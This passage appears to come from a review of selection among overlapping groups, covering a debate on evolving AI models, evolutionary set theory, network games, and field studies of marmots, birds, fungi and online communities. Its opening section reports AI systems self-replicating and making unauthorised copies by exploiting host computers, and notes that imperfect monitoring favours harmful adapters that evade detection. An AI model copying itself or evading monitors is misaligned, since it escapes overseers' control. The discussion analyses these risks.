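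Müller and colleagues argue that when anyone can copy and modify a model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all select for different things, the result looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners bred most crops and dogs without a central plan. He cites dog breeds as evidence that breeders with different aims make it less likely that all AI will develop in one direction.

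His comparison works better for separate copies of a model than for a shared one. Dog breeds diverged because breeders kept their animals apart. If ten companies each train their own copy of a model, those copies can diverge in the same way. If all ten send feedback to a provider that retrains one model, they are like breeders sharing the same dogs, and the model's next version may not suit any of them particularly well. Each company still decides which of its teams continue, but not how the shared model changes.

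In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even controlled breeding can fail, because testers judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic faults. Boudry accepts the risk but points out that breeders of plants and animals also worked for millennia without understanding the underlying mechanisms. Shared components make the risk more serious, because a fault that testers miss in one can appear in every team that uses it.

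Humans could also lose control of copying. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instructions and made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They argue that these abilities, which they do not attribute to evolution, could make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry agrees that AI reproducing without supervision would be dangerous, and he supports a ban on releasing such AI.

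Their original paper warned that imperfect control favours whatever escapes it. Suppose an operator removes a harmful adapter only from the teams where monitoring detects it. The remaining copies will tend to be the hardest to detect, and if the teams exchange parts, those copies can spread back into the cleaned teams. Removing failed teams is therefore not enough to control a part that can move between teams. Müller and colleagues recommend tracking the origin of adapters and merged models, and these records would also show each new team's parent teams. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, also propose that risk assessments cover the surrounding system of agents as well as the model.

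## Mathematical models of individuals who act in several groups at once

An operator who copies whole teams can count each team's successors, but in many populations nobody copies groups. People imitate one another and organisms reproduce as individuals, even if they belong to several groups at once. Mathematical models of such populations therefore usually track individuals. An individual's successors in these models are the members of the next round who inherit or imitate its behaviour. Groups affect how many successors an individual has, but do not have successors themselves.

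### Evolutionary set theory

*Evolutionary dynamics in set structured populations* (Tarnita, Antal and colleagues, 2009) models a society in which people belong to several "sets" at once, such as a workplace, a club and a university class. Each of the N individuals belongs to exactly K of the M sets. Each is either a cooperator, who helps others at some loss to themselves, or a defector, who does not help.

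In each round, two individuals play one game for each set they share, so colleagues who also belong to the same club play twice. In each game, a cooperator gives up an amount c so that the other player gains b. An individual's fitness depends on its total payoff. N newcomers then replace the whole population. Each newcomer imitates someone from the previous round and is more likely to choose a fitter individual. It copies that individual's behaviour and all K memberships, but with a small probability it picks its behaviour at random instead, and with probability v it picks its sets at random.

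Tarnita and colleagues derived the condition under which cooperators outnumber defectors in the long run. It holds for large populations in which payoffs have only a small effect on fitness and random changes of behaviour are rare:

b/c > [K/(M − K)] × (ν + 2) + [M/(M − K)] × (ν² + 3ν + 3)/[ν(ν + 2)]

Here ν equals 2Nv, which is twice the average number of newcomers who pick new sets in each round. With ten sets and one membership each, the formula gives these thresholds:

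| ν | Newcomers who pick a new set, per round | Benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 17.7 |
| 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 12.5 |

If people rarely change sets, imitation gradually brings everyone into the same one, because newcomers copy memberships as well as behaviour. Cooperators then help defectors as often as they help one another. If people change sets constantly, a cooperator's imitators scatter before they can benefit from each other's help. At moderate rates, a cooperator sometimes enters a set with few defectors, and its imitators join it. They help one another, which attracts more imitators, and the cluster grows until defectors find it. By then, other cooperators may have started a cluster elsewhere.

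When the number of memberships per individual, K, is far below the number of sets, M, the best rate is close to ν = √(M/K), and the lowest ratio that supports cooperation is about 1 + 2√(K/M). This gives 1.06 for one membership among a thousand sets. For one among ten, it gives 1.63, well below the 2.1 from the full formula, so the approximation is reliable only when there are very many sets.

### More memberships, and a rule that reverses their effect

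Extra memberships make cooperation harder in this model. Tarnita and colleagues calculated that, with 100 individuals and ten sets, the lowest ratio sufficient for cooperation is 2.17 if everyone belongs to one set, 7.94 if everyone belongs to five and 104.7 if everyone belongs to nine.

The reason is that strangers share more sets. If two people each pick K of the M sets independently, they share K²/M sets on average. With ten sets in total, they share 2.5 if each belongs to five and 8.1 if each belongs to nine. A cooperator in nine sets therefore helps a stranger almost as much as it helps its own imitators. If everyone belonged to all ten sets, all memberships would be identical, and no ratio would be high enough.

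The required ratio also depends on population size. In a very large population, the formula gives minimums of 2.10, 7.19 and 49.7 for the same three cases. In a small population, helping someone also strengthens a noticeable share of one's competition for places in the next round, which more than doubles the required ratio when there are nine memberships.

Tarnita and colleagues then extended the model so that a cooperator helps only people who share at least a certain number of sets with it.

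| Memberships per individual | Shared sets needed before a cooperator helps | Lowest sufficient benefit-to-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 1 | 7.94 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.58 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.02 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.16 |
| 9 | 8 | 104.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 2.17 |

When members of five sets help only those who share all five, the ratio falls to 1.16, far below the figure for a single membership. There are 252 ways to choose five sets from ten, so a stranger with random memberships has a 1 in 252 chance of sharing all five. Most of the help therefore goes to people who copied their memberships from the same source, and who probably copied the same behaviour.

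But this rule also removes the overlap. Having exactly the same memberships is an equivalence relation, so it divides the population into 252 separate groups. In a large population, the threshold is the same as for 252 sets when each individual belongs to only one. The same reasoning explains the last row of the table. Choosing nine sets out of ten amounts to choosing one to leave out, which creates ten separate groups, as a single membership does.

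When people must share four of their five sets to help each other, the groups of helpers still overlap. Ann can share four sets with Bob, and Bob four with Carol, while Ann and Carol share only three. The ratio of 2.02 is still slightly better than with one membership, so overlap is compatible with cooperation if people help only those who share most of their groups.

An operator could impose a similar rule on AI agents by letting them read one another's notes only if they serve the same combination of teams. Note-writing would then spread more easily by selection, but each note would reach fewer agents. The ratios in the table measure how easily cooperation spreads, not how much good it does.

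### Why a growing set need not be a successful one

In Tarnita and colleagues' model, only individuals have fitness. They contrast the model with standard group selection because selection acts only on individuals and no set ever replaces another. They also write that successful sets attract more members, which can sound like selection among sets even though the model includes none.

The growth of a set would also be a poor measure of its fitness. Suppose a programmer belongs to a helpful work team and to a chess club full of defectors. The programmer does well because of the team, and two newcomers copy everything about the programmer, including both memberships. The club gains two members even though it lowered the programmer's payoff. Counting the newcomers in both sets also turns two people into four new members. Everyone has K memberships, so dividing by K corrects the total, but it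 still gives the chess club half the credit for a success that it made less likely.

Fu, Tarnita and Christakis (2012) used set theory to model individuals who can treat members of their own sets differently from outsiders. They found conditions under which individuals evolve to favour their own sets without any explicit conflict between groups, so this favouritism is weak evidence that groups have competed.

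### Public goods games on networks

Many kinds of cooperation help a whole group at once. In a public goods game, each cooperator contributes to a common pot, the total is multiplied by a factor R, and all members receive equal shares, including those who contributed nothing. If R is smaller than the number of members, a cooperator gets back less than one unit for each unit contributed. Within any one game, a player therefore earns more by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

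*Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) reviews a 2008 model by Santos and colleagues that places these games on a network. A player with k neighbours takes part in k + 1 games, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour. On a square grid, the players in each game form the same cross-shaped group that Godfrey-Smith rejected as a unit of selection. Each player compares its total payoff from all its games with that of one random neighbour, and may copy the neighbour if the neighbour's total is higher. The model again assigns fitness to the players rather than to the groups.

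Santos and colleagues compared two rules for how much cooperators contribute. Under the first, a cooperator contributes 1 to each game, so one with nine neighbours contributes 10 across ten games and one with a single neighbour contributes 2 across two. Under the second, each cooperator contributes 1 in total, divided equally among their games, which comes to 0.1 per game for the first player and 0.5 for the second. *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020), a review, compares the first rule to taxes that accumulate and the second to a limited resource that players divide. Under the second rule, whatever a player gives to one game is unavailable to the others, as with an agent's computing time.

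The per-person cost produced much more cooperation on networks with a few highly connected hubs. Cooperation became viable once R reached about 0.3 times the average group size, less than half the threshold on regular grids. A hub collects payoffs from many games, so its neighbours tend to copy it whether it cooperates or defects. A cooperating hub then gains because its imitators start contributing to its games, while a defecting hub loses because its imitators stop. In set theory, extra memberships hurt cooperation when everyone has them, but here cooperation benefits because a few players have many more than the rest.

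It is less clear how much of this effect comes from the hubs. Peña and Rochat (2012), in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, point out that building groups from a network always produces as many groups as players, gives a player with many games a large group of its own, and makes the groups overlap heavily. Perc and colleagues give the example of six people who work in four groups. Rebuilding the groups using only a network of who works with whom produces six groups, one of which contains everybody.

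Peña and Rochat instead listed players and groups separately and recorded who belongs to which group, so they could vary the number of games per player, group size and overlap independently. According to Perc and colleagues, Peña and Rochat found that overlap was a key driver of cooperation, which helps explain the high levels of cooperation in the model with hubs. When players could copy anyone they shared a game with, not just their direct neighbours, cooperation rose slightly on a ring but fell on networks with hubs.

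### Hypergraphs and two meanings of overlap

A hypergraph is a network in which one link can join any number of individuals, so each link can represent a group. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary game on any hypergraph*, derived the lowest R at which selection favours cooperation for any arrangement of fixed groups. In one version of their model, a random individual dies, and the others in its groups compete to fill its place with a copy. For a very large population in groups of four, their formula gives these values:

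| Groups per individual | Members that two overlapping groups share | Lowest R that favours cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.00 |

In a single isolated group of four, R would have to exceed 4. If each individual joins a third group, the threshold rises because its help goes to more individuals. If two groups share two members instead of one, the threshold falls because the same individuals meet in both groups, and more of a cooperator's help reaches those likely to be its copies.

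"Overlap" can therefore mean that individuals belong to many groups, which hinders cooperation here as in set theory, or that groups share many members, which helps it. Wang and colleagues measure the second kind of overlap on a scale that reaches 1 when overlapping groups have identical members, so that the population is again partitioned into separate groups.

Wang and colleagues do give groups a fitness in a later paper, *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025). A group's fitness is the average fitness of its members, and each shared member counts fully in every group it belongs to. This double counting gave a wrong total in the example of three agents, but it does no harm here because group fitness only affects which group an individual looks at when choosing someone to imitate. The groups are permanent and leave no successors.

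Cooperation spread most easily when individuals chose whom to imitate by favouring groups with high fitness and then copying a random member. Copying a successful member of a successful group worked less well, probably because defectors tend to do best within a group. When individuals chose a group at random, the threshold was always higher than in an isolated group, and overlap had no effect on it.

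Wang and colleagues average an individual's payoffs over its groups, whereas Santos and colleagues add them up. Averaging removes the advantage that hubs get from playing more games. The same choice arose with the bug-handling agent, for which adding was correct. Applying either model to real agents would first require finding out whether a second team adds to an agent's success or dilutes it.

*Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) studies games in which each extra cooperator adds more, or less, to the group's return than the one before. Hypergraphs in which a few individuals belong to very many groups again promoted cooperation, but the outcome depended strongly on where the first cooperators were.

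Overlapping groups can affect selection even when fitness doesn't depend on how individuals interact. In *Fixation dynamics on hypergraphs*, Liu and Masuda (2023) gave one type of individual a constant fitness advantage. At each step, their model picks a parent, favoring fitter individuals, and the parent converts every other member of one of its groups to its own type. In a population of four where every three individuals form a group, a single newcomer with twice the fitness of the others takes over 44% of the time, compared with 53% in the standard model without groups. Every hypergraph they examined weakened selection relative to the standard model, while most ordinary networks strengthen it under the same conditions.

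The result applies only when a parent replaces a whole group at once. If it replaced one member at a time, the model would be equivalent to an ordinary network. For AI teams, the risk would be greatest if an operator regularly replaced all the agents in a team with copies of one promising agent. An agent that had only been lucky could then spread through several teams before a better agent had shown its value.

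### Group boundaries and the use of AI

People who use AI can also influence one another within and between groups. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) simulated people who use AI either as a complement, asking it for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, or as a substitute that does most of the work for them. The people are the model's individuals. Each person's fitness is their current skill, and their successors are those who copy their way of using AI.

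In each generation, people try to learn from the most skilled person in their group. Most copies fall short of the original, but a few turn out better and raise the standard for the next generation. The simulation assumes that AI makes the average copy better and the copies more alike, and that both effects are stronger for substitute users. Substitute users therefore do better at first but produce fewer exceptional results. In one comparison of separate populations, AI reduced both average error and variation by 50% for substitute users, and reduced them by 20% and 5% respectively for complement users. The population with complement users overtook the other after 18 generations.

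Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 people at random among three groups. One group started without AI, one with 10% complement users and one with 10% substitute users. People learned skills only within their group, but they could copy ways of using AI from outside it. In one run, they looked for someone to copy within their own group with probability 0.85 and in the whole population otherwise. Complement use became dominant in all three groups. Without groups, substitute use took over. In a broader test with 100 runs, complement use spread across the population only when this probability was above about 0.9. Copying mostly within groups protected complement users long enough for their group's best members to pull ahead.

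The groups in this simulation never split, die out or found new groups. They matter because members learn from their group's best member, so a person's future skill depends on how the whole group has used AI. This dependence fits multilevel selection in the broad sense, but Zhong and colleagues never calculate a fitness for a group. They also acknowledge that the underlying theory of cultural learning has little quantitative support from real data.

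Nobody in the simulation belongs to two groups. A member of two groups could carry substitute use from one to the other, so widespread double membership would probably have the same effect as a weaker boundary. Complete isolation would not work either, because complement use could then never spread to other groups. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, a model of how people repay help within separate groups, also leaves out overlapping membership and notes that including it might change the results significantly.

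A single AI that suggested the same ideas to everyone would make the groups more alike, even if no person connected them. The simulation does not include this effect, because it draws each learner's result separately. Zhong and colleagues recommend preserving boundaries between organisations and training several specialised models. Specialised models might reduce the problem, but the simulation assumes one general AI system, so it does not test the recommendation to train them.

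### Splitting resources among coalitions

*Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues, 2014) models agents that can each work in several coalitions at once. An agent divides a fixed amount of some resource, such as time or processing power, among its coalitions. Its shares sum to at most one, much like membership weights. Each coalition earns a value that depends on the resources it receives, and only its contributors may share that value. Nothing reproduces in these games, so a coalition's value is a payoff and not a fitness. An operator could connect the two by starting new teams in proportion to the value existing teams earned.

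Overlap can increase what agents achieve. Suppose three agents have two units of resource each, and each task needs three units and earns 1. If every agent must stay in one coalition, they can complete only one task, because three blocks of two units cannot form two groups of three. If one agent gives one unit to each of the others, they complete two tasks. The total value of 2 counts nothing twice, because each task has its own value and each unit goes to only one task. Dividing units this way suits rival resources like processing time, but not a stored fact that both coalitions can use in full.

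The agents still have to agree on how to divide each coalition's value. In another example from Chalkiadakis and colleagues, firm 1 has four units and firm 2 has six. A large task needs five units and earns 15, and a small task needs four and earns 10. The firms complete two large tasks together. Firm 2 puts four units into task A and two into task B, and firm 1 supplies the rest. If firm 2 receives 8 from A and 6 from B, it earns 14 in total, so it can do better by leaving both and completing a large task alone for 15. If it receives 7 from B instead, it gains nothing by leaving both.

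Firm 2 could still leave only task A and use those four units to complete a small task alone, earning 10 instead of 8. It gains from this only if firm 1 keeps cooperating on task B as before, in which case firm 2 receives 17 in total. If firm 1 ends that cooperation too, firm 2 is left with 10. Chalkiadakis and colleagues therefore define several standards of stability, according to how the remaining partners treat an agent that withdraws from some of its coalitions. If partners end all cooperation with such an agent, then under some fairly general conditions every stable outcome produces the highest possible total value.

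The same issue affects the earlier test of what an agent would lose by leaving one team while staying in another, because the loss may depend on how its remaining teammates react. How each coalition pays its members also matters. If firm 2 received 10 from A and 5 from B, each firm would still earn 15 in total, but firm 2 would no longer gain by leaving A, even if B continued.

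## Measurements in animals, fungi and human organisations with shared members

Mathematical models take group membership as given, but field researchers have to infer it from who shares a burrow, a feeder or a website, and their method affects what they can conclude about group fitness. In the animal studies below, an individual's successors are its offspring, though researchers often measure survival or the chance of breeding instead of counting offspring. Studies of human groups use a group's growth or survival as its fitness, so a group that survives counts as its own successor.

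### Marmots that visit several groups

Yellow-bellied marmots are large ground squirrels that live in colonies and hibernate through the winter. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* (Philson, Martin and Blumstein, 2025) is based on 19 years of observations of marmots at seven sites in a Colorado valley. The data include 42,369 friendly interactions, such as grooming, greeting and play.

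The researchers assigned each marmot to only one group per year, with a partial exception for adult males. Two marmots shared space if they used the same burrow, or if observers saw or trapped them in the same place within a day. An algorithm then sorted the animals into about 180 groups averaging 7.65 members. Adult males often mate with females from several families and spend time with several groups, so the researchers added each male to the social network of every group in which he had interacted with at least one member. They still counted his own social position and survival only in the group the algorithm had assigned him to.

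This avoids counting one male's survival twice, and the networks of the other groups still include him. However, the analysis relates his survival to the structure of only one of the groups he lived in.

Philson and colleagues applied contextual analysis to four social traits, measuring each for both the individual and its group. For instance, they paired an individual's number of partners with the share of possible relationships that existed in its group. They measured fitness only for individuals, as survival over the summer, survival over the winter, whether a female weaned a litter, and how many pups she weaned.

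Female marmots reproduced more successfully if they had few direct partners but short chains of relationships to the rest of the group. Adult females and yearling males survived hibernation more often in groups that were hard to split. Hibernation survival was lower for adult females in tightly clustered groups and for adult males in groups whose members were socially close. Social traits had no detectable effect on summer survival, although marmots may have begun living in groups partly to avoid predators, which cause 98% of summer deaths.

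The average strength of selection was 0.76 (standard error 0.26) for individual traits and 1.03 (standard error 0.43) for group traits. Philson and colleagues conclude that selection on group structure was at least as strong as selection on individual behaviour. The difference between the averages is small compared with their uncertainty, so it is safer to conclude that both matter and neither is clearly stronger. Some of the group effects lost statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests.

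The result for adult males is the most vulnerable to overlap, because they are the marmots most likely to belong to several groups at once. It is based on 109 yearly records of 58 males. One could check it by giving each male an average of his groups' structures, weighted by how often he interacted with each group. The groups also reorganise annually, and marmots that reach adulthood live about four years on average, so each belongs to several groups in turn, but this is less of a problem than belonging to several at once.

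The study is observational, so an unmeasured difference between groups could explain some of the effects. Philson and colleagues also measured selection but did not show that the population evolved in response.

### Birds and beetles with their own sets of associates

Researchers can avoid drawing group boundaries by describing each animal's surroundings separately. Farine and Sheldon (2015), in *Selection for territory acquisition is modulated by social network structure*, did this for great tits in Wytham Woods near Oxford, where flocks form and break up throughout the winter. Antennas at 65 feeders detected birds with electronic tags. The researchers then used a statistical model to identify flocks from bursts of arrivals, and found 73,737 flocks among 1,053 birds in the first winter. The link between two birds ranged from 0, if they never appeared in the same flock, to 1, if they always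 appeared together.

The trait was the week in which a bird first appeared in the wood. A bird's surroundings were the average arrival week of its associates, weighted by the strength of its links to them. If a bird has a link of 0.6 to one that arrived in week 1 and a link of 0.2 to one that arrived in week 9, its surroundings are (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 9)/0.8, or week 3. These weights come from observation, although the researchers still had to decide that time spent together was a good measure of influence.

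The measure of fitness was whether a first-year bird went on to breed in the wood. About half of great tits die each year, so a bird that misses its first breeding season may never breed. The table gives the effects in standardised units.

| Winter | First-year birds | Effect of arriving late | Effect of having late associates | Associates' contribution to total selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011/12 | 520 | −0.776 | +1.152 | +0.332 |
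| 2012/13 | 152 | −0.220 | +1.021 | +0.192 |
| 2013/14 | 411 | −0.325 | +0.463 | +0.162 |

Arriving late reduced a bird's chance of breeding, but having late associates increased it. Late birds tended to associate with one another. Farine and Sheldon calculated the associates' contribution to total selection by multiplying the effect of late associates by a measure of how similar associates were in arrival time. In the first winter, that contribution offset about 43% of the disadvantage of arriving late, and in the third it offset half. The second winter followed the worst breeding season in 53 years, so there were few young birds, and neither effect was statistically clear.

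The offset depends on how one measures similarity. McDonald, Farine and colleagues (2017), in *Assortment and the analysis of natural selection on social traits*, later showed that some measures are unsuitable for this calculation. In the first winter, similarity was 0.288 among all great tits and 0.359 among first-year birds. Using the figure for first-year birds would raise the offset from 0.33 to 0.41. The usual shortcut for separate groups gave a wrong total at this same step in the example of three agents.

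Associates tended to breed closer together than other birds, so they competed for the same nest boxes. A bird whose rivals arrived late had a head start, probably at their expense. The regression therefore detects a real effect of the social surroundings, but late birds probably did not make their flocks more successful.

In *Population Age Structure Shapes Selection On Social Behaviour In A Long-Lived Insect*, Cook, Costello and colleagues (2024) set up twelve separate populations of forked fungus beetles, which live on bracket fungi. Six populations held younger beetles and six held older ones. According to *Social network and fitness data from age-structured populations of forked fungus beetles* (2023), observers recorded which beetles were within 5 centimetres of each other, three times a day for eight days in each session. The beetles were therefore grouped at two levels, since each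 had its own set of partners, which overlapped with the sets of others, inside a population with a clear boundary.

Older beetles reproduced more, but males did worse when they interacted with old males, and females did worse in older populations. The evidence for the population effect is stronger because the researchers set the age of each population. The beetles chose which others they interacted with, so some other difference in the males that met old rivals could explain why they did worse.

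Other studies of the same species rely less on overlapping neighbourhoods. Formica, McGlothlin and colleagues (2011), in *Phenotypic Assortment Mediates The Effect Of Social Selection*, found that large males with small social partners mated most successfully in a wild population. Costello, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Multilevel Selection On Social Network Traits Differs Between Sexes In Experimental Populations*, compared whole populations kept apart from each other. Well-connected males mated more often regardless of their population's structure, while females reproduced less in populations with many interactions, regardless of their own position.

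### Limits of measuring neighbourhoods

Overlap between neighbourhoods makes statistical tests less reliable. Standard tests assume that observations are independent, but the surroundings of two animals or plants that live side by side are not, because they share many neighbours. Sanderson, Augat and colleagues (2016) warn about this in *Scale dependence of sex ratio in wild plant populations*, a study of *Silene vulgaris*, a wildflower whose plants are either female or hermaphrodite.

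Researchers mapped 668 plants in two populations and calculated the share of hermaphrodites around each plant at different distances. Within half a metre, a plant had two neighbours on average, and the variance of this share was 0.174. Within six metres, it had 133 neighbours on average, and the variance was only 0.005. The researchers did not measure fitness. But if plants influenced one another over six metres, they would all have nearly the same surroundings, leaving little for selection to act on, whereas their surroundings would differ greatly if they influenced only their nearest neighbours. A researcher who chooses the wrong distance can therefore miss an effect of neighbours altogether.

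*Multilevel Selection and Neighbourhood Effects from Individual to Metapopulation* (Laiolo and Obeso, 2012) is a rare study that estimates the fitness of groups separately from that of their members. It covers populations of Dupont's larks on separate patches of steppe in Spain's Ebro Valley. Only 3% of marked males moved between patches, so the populations were close to a partition. The researchers used lifespan as the measure of a male's fitness and annual growth rate as the measure of a population's.

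Laiolo and Obeso measured the complexity of male birds' songs by counting the distinct phrases in each. Among 32 males, those with the most complex songs lived longest, but those with the simplest songs also outlived males with songs of average complexity. Males lived longest when their neighbours' songs were of intermediate complexity. Among 19 populations, growth was fastest where the songs were complex and the nearest other population had simple ones. Laiolo and Obeso suggest that birds looking for a home are drawn to complex songs. If so, a population may grow partly by taking birds that would have settled in another, and its growth rate would then overstate what its own members produced. Both samples are also small for detecting curved relationships or effects between populations.

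### Fungi with several plants, and plants with several fungi

Mycorrhizal fungi live in and around plant roots. They supply plants with minerals such as phosphorus and receive carbon in return, mostly as sugars. One fungus can connect several plants, and one plant can host several fungi, so their partnerships overlap on both sides.

A partner in such a network could take resources from many others and give little back. In *Reciprocal Rewards Stabilize Cooperation in the Mycorrhizal Symbiosis*, Kiers, Duhamel and colleagues (2011) tested what prevents this by changing how much each side could offer. Plants sent more carbon to the fungi that supplied more phosphorus, and fungi transferred more phosphorus to the roots that supplied more carbon. Alastair Fitter, a biologist who was not involved in the study, told The Scientist that the result contradicted the accepted view that the plant controls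 the exchange.

Having several partners makes this mutual control possible. Discover contrasts mycorrhizal fungi with rhizobia, bacteria that supply some plants with nitrogen. A plant can cut off oxygen to rhizobia that produce too little, and the rhizobia cannot retaliate. A mycorrhizal fungus that trades with several plants can give less to one that returns little, and a plant that trades with several fungi can do the same. In evolutionary set theory models, overlap hindered cooperation because cooperators helped everyone who shared a set with them. Plants and fungi can instead direct their help to the partners that return it.

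The carbon a plant sends to each fungus is a natural basis for dividing the plant's membership among them, because carbon sent to one is unavailable to the others. But Kiers and colleagues measured trade between partners, which is only indirect evidence of how many successors each partner leaves.

In a later experiment, described in *Decreasing relatedness among mycorrhizal fungi in a shared plant network*, van 't Padje, Klein and colleagues (2021) grew fungi between two host plants and varied how closely related the fungi were. Less related fungi formed larger networks, but the plants did not benefit, so network size was a misleading measure of how well the plants were doing.

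Plants and mycorrhizal fungi may not need reciprocal rewards to sustain their partnership, even though such rewards succeed in experiments. Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co-evolution model explains mutualism stability*, simulated a plant and a fungus that could not choose their partners. Stable cooperation could still evolve because each partner's fitness depended on the other's, though extinction or temporary parasitism could also occur.

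### The dispute over fungal networks in forests

Kiers and colleagues worked with arbuscular fungi, which grow inside root cells. Many forest trees depend on ectomycorrhizal fungi, which form a sheath around the root instead. *Forests trapped in nitrogen limitation*, a 2014 paper that modelled trade between trees and these fungi, assumed that trees could favour better partners but noted that this still needed testing.

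Some ecologists have made the larger claim that trees support one another through the fungi they share. *Inter-plant communication through mycorrhizal networks mediates complex adaptive behaviour in plant communities* (2015) explains how this could benefit the fungus. A fungus that receives more carbon than it needs from one plant could pass some to another, and so still have a source of carbon if the first plant died. The paper cites an experiment in which ponderosa pines received carbon and defence signals from damaged Douglas firs. Because the explanation relies on the fitness of the fungus, it doesn't require the group of trees to have a fitness of its own.

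In 2023, Justine Karst, Melanie Jones and Jason Hoeksema accepted that the networks exist but found no strong evidence that trees or seedlings benefit from them, according to the University of Alberta's *Do trees really 'talk' to each other through underground fungal networks?* (2023). ScienceAlert reports that they checked more than 1,500 papers and found that the percentage of unsupported claims had doubled in 25 years. Some of these claims came from their own earlier papers. Hoeksema had welcomed the 2011 experiments, saying in The Daily Star's *Trading Roots* that they supported the idea of a market with choice on both sides. That idea is compatible with the 2023 findings, because a fungus can trade with each of its plants without the plants doing anything for one another.

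To show that one tree supports another through a fungus, researchers need to trace carbon from the first tree, rule out a route through the soil, and find the carbon in the second tree's own tissue. They also need to show that this carbon helps the second tree grow or survive. *Mycorrhizal network*, a 2025 study of orchids and pines, notes that critics see other explanations for the observed transfers, including carbon that never leaves the fungus. *Fungi between threat and promise*, a review from February 2026, calls for chemical tracing and for controls that block the fungal connection. *Evidence for resource transfer via common endophyte networks* (Waschk, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) reported transfer through a related kind of network, formed by fungi that live inside plant tissue.

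The effect on growth and survival matters for group fitness because trees joined by a fungus form a group in Sober and Wilson's sense only if they affect one another's fitness. A map of the fungal threads cannot establish that they do.

### Clubs that compete for the same people

People who belong to several clubs have to divide their free time among them. In *An Ecology of Affiliation* (1983), the sociologist Miller McPherson developed this into a theory of how clubs grow and shrink. Voluntary associations, such as choirs, unions and sports clubs, tend to recruit people of a certain age, education and occupation, a range McPherson called the association's niche. Associations with overlapping niches compete for members, much as species compete for food.

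His model adapts the equations that ecologists use for competing species. In their standard form, the growth of group 1 is:

growth = r × N_1 × (K − N_1 − aN_2)/K

N_1 and N_2 are the numbers of members in groups 1 and 2. r is the rate at which group 1 grows when it is small and has no competitor, and K is the size it would reach alone. The coefficient a is the number of places in group 1 that each member of group 2 takes up. If two identical groups could each reach 100 members alone, both level off at about 67 when a is 0.5. They level off at 125 when a is −0.2, which means that each group attracts members to the other.

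A person in both groups counts towards both N_1 and N_2. This causes no error in predicting the size of each group, because each has its own equation. But N_1 + N_2 can exceed the number of people, so adding the two groups' growth does not give the growth of the population.

Associations can also have overlapping niches without sharing members, as when two choirs compete for the same altos but have none in common. Pamela Popielarz and McPherson (1995) therefore looked at how long individual memberships lasted. People left soonest if they were unlike the other members, or if many other associations recruited people like them. This supports the idea of competition, but length of membership is only one part of a club's success, since a club that loses members quickly can survive by recruiting quickly.

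### Online groups with shared users

Online groups record who takes part, so researchers can measure shared membership directly. Wang, Butler and Ren (2013) followed 240 discussion groups on Usenet, an early system of internet forums, for 64 months. Groups that shared more members with other groups grew more slowly afterwards, and the effect was stronger for larger groups. Wang and colleagues concluded that the groups were competing for their members' time and attention.

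Zhu, Kraut and Kittur (2014) studied 5,673 communities on Wikia, a company that hosted wikis, which are websites that users write together. Wikis that shared more members with other wikis were more likely to survive. Young wikis also benefited from having members who played a central role in an older one. Zhu and colleagues suggested that shared members bring good practices, such as ways of organising pages or dealing with disputes.

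Both results can appear in the same study. In *Identifying Competition and Mutualism Between Online Groups* (2021), TeBlunthuis and Hill studied groups on the discussion site Reddit. When they compared groups with different amounts of overlap, competition seemed strongest where overlap was high. They then estimated how activity in each of a set of groups with many shared users affected later activity in the others, and found widespread mutualism, meaning that the groups helped one another grow.

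These results are compatible because a comparison between groups also reflects conditions that overlapping groups share. Suppose ten groups discuss the same video game, have mostly the same users, and are all shrinking because interest in the game is fading. A comparison across the whole site would show their high overlap alongside poor growth. But each group could still be helping the others, for example if a popular post in one leads its readers to visit the other nine.

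Following groups over time only partly solves this problem. A new version of the game might increase activity in one group this week and in another next week, even if neither group influenced the other. This delay could appear in the statistical model as an effect of one group on the other.

### Why overlap hurts some groups and helps others

A shared member gives each group less time but may bring more knowledge. Suppose someone spends ten hours a week in one online group, then joins a second and spends five hours in each. If ideas from each group make the time in the other 20% more productive, each group gets the equivalent of six hours. The overlap leaves the first group four hours worse off and the second six hours better off, and raises their combined total from ten to twelve.

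If the person had never spent more than five hours in the first group, joining the second would not have harmed the first, and the knowledge would have been a pure gain. Overlap should therefore do less harm when members have spare time.

Discussion groups and wikis may have given different results partly because a discussion group needs a steady supply of new messages, while a wiki page remains useful after its author has left. Knowing how to run a wiki may also help a new community more than a few extra hours of work. The two studies also measured different things, and the same overlap could slow a group's growth but help it last. A wiki with twenty committed editors, for example, might survive for years without growing.

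Cause and effect could also run the other way. As a group declines, its casual members may leave first, which would increase overlap because most of those who remain are enthusiasts who belong to similar groups. A promising wiki might also gain overlap by attracting experienced editors from elsewhere. A website could test for this by recommending certain groups to randomly chosen users and measuring how the extra shared members affected each group.

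### Scarcity in people and in software

The harm Wang and colleagues found is the result least likely to apply to software, because it depends on members having a fixed amount of time. A company with spare hardware can copy an agent that two teams want.

The benefit that Zhu and colleagues found depends on knowledge, which both groups can use in full, so it could also occur when groups share software. People carry much of their know-how with them, so a wiki generally gains an experienced editor's skills only if that editor contributes to it. But a company can copy one AI team's notes into another's memory without sharing any agent, so AI teams could gain the benefit with little or no overlap in membership.

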